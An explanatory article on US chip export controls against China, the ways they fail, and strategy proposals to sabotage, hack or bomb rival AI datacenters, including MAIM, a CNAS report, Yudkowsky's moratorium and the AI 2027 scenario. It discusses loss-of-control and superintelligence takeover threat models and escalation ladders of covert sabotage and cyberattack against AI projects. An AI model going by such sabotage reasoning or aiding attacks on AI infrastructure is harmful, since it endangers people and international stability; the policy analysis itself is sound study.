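# Proposals to sabotage or strike rival AI datacenters if chip export controls fail

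## How chip export controls work and how they can fail

Chip export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to named countries. The United States has used them against China since October 2022. Some restricted chips get through anyway, and the controls may one day stop working. Some strategists say that a state could then hold back a rival's AI by sabotaging, hacking or bombing the datacenters where the rival trains its models.

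### Why states try to control computing power

An AI developer needs people, data, algorithms and compute, which is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. The first three are hard to stop at a border. Algorithms can be published in papers, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Compute comes mostly from specialized chips, physical goods that very few firms can make. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with power over those firms can try to cut off another country's supply, a policy usually called compute denial. Export controls are its main tool.

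The chips matter most in a training cluster, which is a datacenter, or several linked ones, whose chips jointly train one large model. They have to exchange results constantly, so a hundred thousand chips scattered among fifty companies can't easily do the work of a hundred thousand wired into one system. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip), and that Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of roughly 100,000 in Memphis. It cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. According to the paper, the controls reflect planners' belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across a wide range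 of tasks, will dominate for generations.

An attack on a training cluster would be preventive rather than preemptive. A preemptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike, such as one whose tanks have massed at the border. A preventive attack hits something that could become a threat later, such as a factory that will produce tanks in five years. A model still in training is usually closer to the factory. The case for destroying the cluster rests on a forecast of what the finished model could do and a second forecast that milder ways of delaying it won't be enough. Export controls are the main milder way, so how well they work bears directly on the second forecast.

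### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Anyone who wants to ship a chip above a technical threshold to a restricted country must apply for a license. BIS reviews applications case by case or, for the most sensitive goods, with a presumption of denial. The threshold is based mainly on total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to chips made in Taiwan.

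The October 2022 controls restricted both chips and chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified chips for the Chinese market. By CSIS's count, China had about 790,000 of them before a second round of rules ended the trade in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the two rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". A further round in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips depend on. The purpose had also grown. A summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, lists the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its effort to build its own chip industry. By November 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, was praising the latest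 rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Keeping certain chips out of Chinese weapons programs is a much narrower goal than keeping China's whole AI industry behind, and a policy could achieve one without the other.

US export policy has also repeatedly tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to countries well beyond China. The Trump administration scrapped it in May. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and a January 2026 rule put that into effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable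 models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The department later reversed its decision.

The newest rule restricts renting chips through datacenters abroad. BIS filed it on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures.

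In early December, three bills that would tighten export controls further were close to passage as part of the annual defense act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach them had agreed, though Congress still had to pass the package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar the sale to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China and then impose controls directly on foreign firms. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be traceable after they leave the United States. As of November, the White House had commented on the drafts but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China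 export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### Five ways to fail

Chip export controls can fail if the rival smuggles in chips, rents them in other countries, makes its own, or uses training methods that need less compute, including copying from stronger models. They can also fail if the government that imposed them decides to allow sales.

Smuggling is the best-quantified way that export controls fail, though the estimates are still rough. Analysts usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third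 of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so the bottom of Epoch's range is close to the amount already documented, and anything above that is inferred. CNAS (2025), an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers 2024 alone. Its median is around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

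Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware in about a year, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that many of the chips went on to China, and Indonesian police who raided a local subsidiary found empty server racks. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. American authorities confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 but announced no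 charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the same statement, they said 17 people had been charged in six other smuggling investigations.

The proposed remedy, the draft Chip Security Act, lets the government rely on inspections of datacenters, companies' own attestations, or signals that a chip sends out to show where it is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, claims that Nvidia's own people told him in private that they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, but his account became easier to believe at the end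 of November, when Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can locate their chips. Location tracking would do little about chips already in China, or about chips that stay where the buyer promised to keep them while a Chinese company uses them over the internet.

Renting chips abroad was arguably legal until recently. The October 2023 rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the best chips, but those companies could apparently still rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, which quickly rose in the ranking of chip importers. BIS had earlier advised that a company that only supplies computing capacity is not exporting anything, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The agency now says its 2023 rule already covered some of this renting,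 a claim the National Law Review treats with open amusement.

Under the new rule, a company needs a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign datacenter if it knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the datacenter will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is 758 H100s, less than one percent of a 100,000-chip cluster and far fewer than the largest training runs use. If the datacenter won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knew. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license as well, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule does not cover datacenters inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there.

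How much compute Chinese firms rent is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, of which about 9 million were open to commercial rental. Chinese firms could rent from that pool, but so could everyone else, so their real share must be far smaller. Revenue forecasts give another rough guide. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's datacenter revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia, however, expected other buyers to absorb the chips. If even half of the forecast loss reflects Chinese demand, renting is a large gap in the controls. Renting also puts some of the compute that China uses in third countries,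 which complicates any plan to attack it.

China's own chips are a slower but probably more lasting problem for the controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress in April that domestic chips took nearly 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, about half of that from Huawei (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to make 500,000. Market share somewhat overstates how competitive the domestic chips are, because the controls had kept Nvidia's best products out of the market. Each Chinese chip is also well behind Nvidia's best in processing speed and memory. Huawei tries to make up for this by wiring hundreds of its chips into one system, which uses more electricity.

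The tightest constraint is manufacturing. Chinese foundries can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so they pass each wafer through older ones several times, and many of the resulting chips don't work. Even so, Chan cites a plan to go from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which uses figures from 2025, adds that it is hard to assemble enough good chips in one place for a large cluster, because many developers share the domestic supply and the chips are prone to defects. Domestic production would also supply replacements after an attack, so it affects how much delay a strike could cause.

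Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of each chip. Their models rely heavily on mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model runs for each word, and they store numbers at low precision to save memory and computation. Another method is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributes some to the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but doubts that they explain most of China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only up to a point and Chinese labs publish real innovations.

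The figures people quote for this kind of leak are mostly prices. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, is one of the sharpest critics of the controls. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much to use as their American counterparts, with performance within a few percent. A low price can reflect thin margins or a smaller model as well as low training costs, so it is weak evidence about how much compute the training took. American labs also use the same low-precision methods as Chinese labs, and a technique that doubles what a chip can do is worth more to a lab with more chips.

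A government can also loosen its own controls. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the January 2026 rule allowed Nvidia to ship H200s to approved Chinese buyers if the total stayed below half of what it shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States tested the chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip by late 2026, but it is more capable than that suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy group, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation, known as Hopper.

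Few chips were delivered for months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, but in November it announced that it had stopped, without giving a reason. Beijing also limited deliveries by restricting imports to push its companies toward domestic chips. Several large internet firms had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the Hong Kong stock alone is close to Epoch's median estimate for all the smuggling through 2025.

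Licensed chip sales undermine efforts to deny China compute, because a licensed chip gives a Chinese datacenter the same computing power as a smuggled one. The administration would not call these sales a failure of export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of the controls, defended the sales as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that shutting American firms out of China helps their Chinese competitors.

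### Have the controls failed?

Those who think chip export controls are failing mostly point to Chinese AI models. Graylin holds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. In July, he and Jon Rosenwasser cited data from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that controls alone "will largely fail" because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms substitute for chips, and success increasingly depends on how fast a country puts AI to use.

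The OpenRouter figure is weaker evidence of capability than it looks. People choose a model there partly on price, and the Chinese ones are cheap, so they could get most of the traffic even if they lag in capability. Adoption is a fair measure of commercial success, but it is less relevant to the fear behind the attack proposals, which is that a rival will be the first to train a dangerously capable system.

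Chan judges by benchmarks, from mathematics to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, and in April he put the Chinese lag at "several months or more". He thinks the controls slowed Chinese labs in the near term by making large-scale compute scarce, but are unlikely to stop them in the long run. He and Graylin disagree less than their tone suggests, since both put China less than a year or so behind. Neither estimate covers anything released since the spring. Their disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls. The size of the gap doesn't settle this, because the gap might have shrunk faster without the controls, and what remains of it could be due to Chinese labs' shortage of money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

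The American lead in compute is much larger. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. He left out smuggled chips and counted weak and strong chips equally, which matters because most of China's total consisted of domestic chips and chips modified for the Chinese market. Weighting by performance suggests a gap well beyond three to one. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country had about 2 million, compared with roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. This comparison is rough because the second number covers the whole world, including some chips that went to China.

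China seems to have a small fraction of the compute but models that are only months behind. Chan attributes this to a mixture of efficiency, smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Both camps can cite this evidence. The chip counts suggest the controls are working if the goal was to keep China from running AI across its whole economy and armed forces on the American scale, but there is little evidence of success if the goal was a lead of several years in the best model.

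China may also not be in the race that the controls are meant to win. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and care more about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the clearest sign of this in how Beijing has treated the H200, because a country racing all-out would not turn away a chip better than its own. This is a good argument but not a decisive one, since a government that expects a long contest and doesn't trust Washington to keep selling might accept weaker chips now to avoid depending on American supply later.

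Harithas asks whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one lab to keep up. For a state worried about one dangerous model, that test is probably more useful than his national totals. He thinks China can do it in the near term, by pooling smuggled, modified and domestic chips into clusters of 100,000 and perhaps several times that. He expects this approach to fail later, when a single competitive model requires millions of chips. On this view the controls could look like a failure for years and still hold China back around 2030, so it would be a mistake to give up on them early. But the forecast depends on training continuing to require ever more chips, and Harithas allows that China may find methods that don't. He adds that China would have every reason to hide such a breakthrough, and that the United States might learn of it only a year or two afterwards.

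## What the strategy writing proposes, and in what order

Hardly any of this literature explicitly argues for destroying a rival's chips if export controls fail to keep the rival from getting them. The texts that discuss attacks on datacenters differ on who would attack and what would trigger an attack. Some advocate an attack in certain cases, while others only expect one or list it as an option. Nearly all of them discuss chip controls, but often as a separate policy with a different target.

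### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known text is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their central claim is that the great powers can already cripple each other's AI projects, and that this should keep any of them from trying to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD).

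The argument starts with a state that is about to build a superintelligence. If the state keeps the system under control, it may gain a military advantage that nobody else can ever overcome. If it loses control, the resulting catastrophe may spread beyond its borders. Either outcome gives a rival reason to stop the project, even if it can't tell which is more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the rival also has the means, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Since every state can foresee this, each should hesitate to make a bid for dominance that the others would stop.

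The argument still works for a government that does not fear losing control of AI. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a government that fears its rival only has to believe that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is possible. This makes it easier to persuade defense ministries of MAIM than of most arguments about AI risk, which require officials to accept many claims about how AI systems might misbehave.

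MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only fairly loosely. Nuclear retaliation follows an enemy's strike and deters because the punishment would be terrible, whereas sabotage under MAIM only works if it comes before the rival finishes its AI project. A government that is serious about the threat must therefore be ready to launch a preventive attack based on a forecast. Because sabotage would do far less damage than a nuclear exchange, the threat is easier to believe, but a government may also be quicker to carry it out.

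An aggressive attempt by one state to dominate AI on its own would trigger an attack. The clearest case is what the three authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation designs a more capable successor. They write that if humanity attempts this at all, it should do so in a controlled setting, with long preparation and oversight. Owning many chips would not be a trigger in itself. If China filled its datacenters with smuggled H200s and used them to run factories and hospitals, this argument would not give another state grounds to attack.

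The acts form an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts ranked from mild to severe. Espionage is at the bottom, since a state has to find out what its rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. The next step is covert sabotage, which spoils or slows a training run without revealing who did it. Overt cyberattacks rank above that, followed by kinetic attacks, which physically destroy the datacenter. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which states threaten things unrelated to AI or move up their existing military escalation ladders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that some leaders "may contemplate" kinetic attacks on datacenters if the milder measures falter, but they call such attacks "likely unnecessary".

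A state moves up this ladder when a milder attack has failed. A failed trade restriction doesn't put it on the ladder at all.

It is harder to say whether the paper recommends any of this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reads it as a forecast that countries *will* forcibly stop rivals who race to superintelligence, first by hacking their datacenters and then perhaps by striking them. The paper's wording mostly supports him. But the paper also advises governments on how to keep the threat effective. It says states should explain their escalation ladders clearly to each other, build datacenters far from cities, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them. One of the first commenters on the LessWrong post, who otherwise admired the paper, complained that it repeatedly presented desired outcomes as inevitable, and worried that this could become a self-fulfilling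 prophecy.

The complaint is fair, because a government that follows the advice will announce which attacks it is prepared to carry out, and it must prepare them for the announcement to be credible. Those preparations make the forecast more likely to come true. Still, advising a state to be able to sabotage a project is different from advising it to carry out the sabotage, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would consider MAIM a success if no state ever had to sabotage a project.

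*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* also suggests that states could use their ability to sabotage each other's AI projects as leverage to demand access to them. An AI system might inspect the rival's code and report only whether it complies, so that the inspected country gives away no secrets. Under this plan, the threat of attack comes before there are any agreed limits to enforce.

MAIM applies to both sides, so the United States could be the target as well as the attacker. For an American reader, the more immediate warning may be about attacks on American datacenters. The paper compares four strategies: leaving AI developers alone, a worldwide moratorium, an American monopoly, and a balance among several powers. It rejects the monopoly partly because China would anticipate and sabotage it. The United States has most of the world's advanced chips and, by most accounts, the best models,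 so it is the country best placed to make the bid for dominance that the paper warns against.

Export controls and chip tracking belong mainly to the strategy's nonproliferation part, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. The other parts are deterrence and competitiveness, meaning the use of AI to build up a country's own economy and armed forces. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* distinguishes denying compute to terrorists from denying it to powerful states, and describes the second as "worth considering" but not the paper's focus. The division makes sense if deterrence is the main idea. The United States can threaten China's datacenters, but a terrorist group has little to lose, so the only sure way to stop it is to deny it chips.

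*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using sabotage and chip controls at the same time, against different adversaries, rather than keeping sabotage as a fallback in case the controls fail. The logic of MAIM suggests that successful controls could even be dangerous, because a state that can't get chips falls behind, and the state that is falling behind has the most reason to sabotage the leader. Cutting China off from chips completely could make a Chinese attack on an American training cluster more likely.

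Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument, including the claims that a state could tell when a rival was close and that sabotage would delay the rival for long. But the paper is unusually clear about where chip controls belong in the order.

### What the CNAS report recommends

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) brought bombing into the news. The Washington think tank, whose smuggling estimates came up earlier, published it on August 27. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the center's program on Indo-Pacific security and once advised Joe Biden, then vice president, on national security. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States and China would do, without taking a position on whether or when it will arrive. He divides this scenario into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it and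 the other doesn't, and both have it.

The report ends with nine recommendations. The second is to keep American resources and technology from aiding China's AI development, which covers chip controls and probably much else. The fifth is to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese attempt to build AGI. In such an exercise, officials act out an imagined crisis to find out what they would need to know and what might go wrong. The others include talks with China, a better way to track progress toward AGI, programs to cushion its effects on society, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI technology if China develops it first.

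So the recommendation is to practice making a decision, and the players in an exercise could well conclude that every form of intervention is a bad idea. The phrase "when and how" slightly favors intervention because it leaves out *whether* to intervene. The item about stealing China's technology offsets this, because a government that was confident of stopping China would have less need to plan for coming second.

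The summary lists chip controls and intervention together, and doesn't make intervention conditional on the controls failing. Washington could start on everything in the list immediately. In a newsletter featuring the report a few days after its release, CNAS (2026) asked how "or whether" to restrict China's access to advanced chips. CNAS still regarded the controls as an open question, so it was probably not proposing intervention as the step that follows them.

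Stokes's list of possible attacks became known mostly through the press. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage about how a "laggard state", the one behind in the race, could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by sending people in or by cyberattack. Stokes thinks such a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He reasons that states already tolerate a certain amount of hacking from each other as something short of war, according to *Съветник на Обама*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

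The last option is bombing, which Stokes writes "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He says conventional weapons are enough to destroy a datacenter. According to Dir.bg, he adds that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

The sentence from Stokes that TechRadar quotes ranks the options by danger, so the "final" option is the most dangerous one, not necessarily the next step if the others fail. A president could use that ranking and still stop at the first option, or take none of them. TechRadar instead presents the list as a sequence in which bombing follows if hacking fails, and most of the press chose this more dramatic reading. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do describe a sequence, with leaders turning to harsher measures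 as gentler ones fail, so it would be easy to assume that Stokes does too.

The verbs also changed between outlets. In the story by Wilkins, the United States, as the laggard, "could" try to sabotage the leader. TechRadar quotes the same words but writes that the United States "should" do it. Both outlets also report that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable, although the report assumes AGI for the sake of argument, without predicting it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the strikes as a "recommendation" that many people have condemned as reckless, although the report had proposed holding an exercise about a week earlier. The entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's views.

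The headlines had some basis, however. At an online event for the report, Stokes, a think-tank analyst, said that agencies such as the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify aggressive measures. *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, a story from the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews, reports this more or less accurately. By asking the Pentagon to work out what evidence would justify a strike, Stokes went beyond listing a strike as a logical possibility. The headline that has him saying it is time to "consider" strikes is close to his position, but the one that has him saying "bomb" overstates it.

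Stokes's trigger is China's progress toward AGI, in particular a "surprise technological breakthrough" that puts it close to AGI or past it. If the breakthrough were a way to train with fewer chips, like the hidden one Harithas warned of, it would also be a failure of chip controls. But either event could happen without the other. China might achieve a breakthrough while the controls were still keeping out nearly every advanced chip, or it might get all the chips it wanted and use them for factories and hospitals, as Chan told Congress it is inclined to do. Under Stokes's trigger, only the breakthrough would raise the question of an attack.

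The strikes he has in mind could come before or after China had AGI. An attack on a cluster that was still training the system would be preventive in the sense explained earlier. An attack once the system was running would aim to take away a capability China already had. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a furious editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the report of suggesting a "preemptive strike".

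Stokes also weakens the best argument for striking. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that the first state to get superintelligence may dominate the rest, and a government that believes this might accept almost any risk to prevent it. Stokes writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would still have to put it to use in its economy and armed forces at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He adds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since AGI here means human-level AI, which is less capable than superintelligence. But if the winner of the race gets a large and uncertain advantage rather than permanent supremacy, a war with China to stop it is very hard to justify.

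Azernews comes closest to presenting attack as the next step after chip controls. Its story says that Washington has already restricted China's access to chips, then describes Stokes's ideas as taking the rivalry "into a far more extreme territory". This is a natural way for a journalist to give background, but the ordering of the two policies by severity is the newspaper's own.

### Force behind an agreed limit

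Other writers connect force to compute much more directly, but they want to use it to enforce an international limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone. In *TIME* magazine in March 2023, he therefore called for an end to all large training runs worldwide, including those by governments and militaries. He also wanted a cap on the compute anyone may use and a record of every GPU sold. If a country refused to go along and was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

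Yudkowsky's proposal is the plainest recommendation in this literature and has the lowest threshold for action. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a state act when a rival makes a bid for dominance, while Yudkowsky would act when anyone builds the cluster, whatever its purpose. In his view, an American cluster would be as much a threat as a Chinese one, because he expects the AI itself to win, whoever builds it.

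A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* sees only a modest difference between Yudkowsky's proposal and the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The commenter writes that Yudkowsky left out everything that would help an official take the proposal seriously: the intermediate steps, the means of tracking chips, a way to reach the agreement, and some assurance that violations would be detected. This is a reasonable criticism of the article's persuasiveness, because the sentence about the airstrike goes straight from a suspicious cluster to a bombing.

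The reaction to the article may have made later writers more careful. In the same discussion, one participant recalled being told that Yudkowsky's mention of force was among the worst things anyone had done for AI policy. Another, who works in Washington, was puzzled by this, because the embarrassing thing there would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force. He noted that American officials already reserve the right to answer some cyberattacks with physical force. But as a third participant replied, Yudkowsky's case is different because the country he would bomb hasn't attacked anyone.

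MIRI's technical governance team later filled in much of what the article had left out. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence. The draft forbids training runs above a fixed amount of computation. It also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two ordinary servers, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. By comparison, the American rule on renting chips abroad applies from 758 H100s.

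The draft's section on "protective actions" allows a member state to stop someone from developing superintelligence if there is credible evidence that they are doing so or are about to start. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and can include cyber operations, seizing chips, and military attacks that disable or destroy the hardware. All of these are a last resort. Except in an emergency, members should first try sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These first steps are open diplomatic and economic measures, whereas the MAIM ladder starts with spying and secret sabotage.

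A further proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, builds the same order into an institution. An international body would monitor AI development and control much of the world's compute. If someone built or ran a dangerous system outside the monitored arrangement, the body would cut off access to the compute and models it controls. States would have their own graduated measures, from collective off-switches to, "in extreme cases", unilateral intervention. The aim is partly to keep any single actor, including the body itself, from becoming a tyrant, which is why states keep the power to act alone.

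In these three proposals, attack does follow when limits on compute fail. But they differ greatly from a proposal to bomb China for getting around American export controls. Washington imposes those controls for its own advantage, and the United States would go on buying chips while China went without. Under the MIRI draft, an American laboratory that broke the limit would be as open to attack as a Chinese one. The distinction is less clear for countries that never signed. Yudkowsky's target is expressly a country outside the agreement, and MIRI's draft also allows action against non-members. A government that had rejected the moratorium might see little difference between a limit imposed by Washington and one imposed by a coalition that Washington leads.

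The vocabulary makes these positions easy to confuse. CNAS (2025), introducing an article about the AGI debate for the magazine *The Dispatch*, described policies ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption meant to ensure that "no one" can build such a system. The second policy is close to Yudkowsky's. If the aim were to stop only China, it would become a way for the United States to win, which he never proposed.

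### Sabotage in a forecast

*AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, describes both failing chip controls and an attack. It is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, which they offer as a forecast, not advice. In the story, China starts out short of compute because of the controls. It smuggles in chips, buys older ones and makes its own, which leaves it with about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. It then gathers its best researchers and much of its hardware in one heavily guarded zone next to a nuclear power station.

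In the scenario, the attacks come later and have a different cause. Chinese spies steal the leading American company's best model early in 2027, and the American president responds by authorizing cyberattacks on the Chinese project. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already cut its main cluster off from outside networks.

In the scenario, an attack follows the partial failure of chip controls, but the reason for it is the theft. This suggests how a government might get from failed controls to sabotage without ever deciding on a policy. The controls leave China behind but still in the race, which gives it a motive to steal, and the theft gives Washington a grievance that it can answer with sabotage. This may be a more realistic path than any of the deliberate ones, though one imagined sequence is not much evidence. The scenario also suggests that sabotage may be hardest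 when a government is angriest, since a country that has just stolen from its rival will expect retaliation.

### Where chip controls come in the order

None of these six texts recommends that the United States attack once its export controls on China have failed. Yudkowsky's article, the MIRI draft and the multi-sovereign proposal call for limits on compute that would apply to everyone, backed by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives chip controls and sabotage different targets. The CNAS report recommends both keeping American technology out of China's AI and rehearsing an intervention, but does not make either depend on the other. In *AI 2027*, the attack is revenge for a theft.

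The connection newspapers draw between failed chip controls and attacks on datacenters has some basis. If a government took Stokes's list seriously but could no longer keep American technology out of China's AI, it would have one fewer recommendation to rely on, and the exercise on intervention would seem more urgent. A government that believed in MAIM would know that a rival with plenty of chips could reach the point of danger sooner. In both cases, failed controls would make an attack more tempting, but the reason for it would still have to be a judgment about what the rival was building.

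| Text | Who would attack whom | Trigger | Acts named | Recommends, predicts or lists | Place of chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) | Any great power against a rival's AI project, including China against the United States | An aggressive bid to dominate AI alone | Espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack, broader hostilities | Predicts attacks; recommends keeping the threat credible | Separate policy, aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states |
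| CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) | The state that is behind against the leader; in the recommendations, the United States against China | China close to AGI or in possession of it, perhaps by surprise | Infiltration, cyberattack, bombing | Lists attacks; recommends an exercise and planning | In the same list of recommendations, with no set order |
| Yudkowsky in *TIME* (March 2023) | Members of a moratorium against a country outside it | Construction of a GPU cluster | Airstrike | Recommends | Worldwide ceiling and chip tracking first, force if someone defies them |
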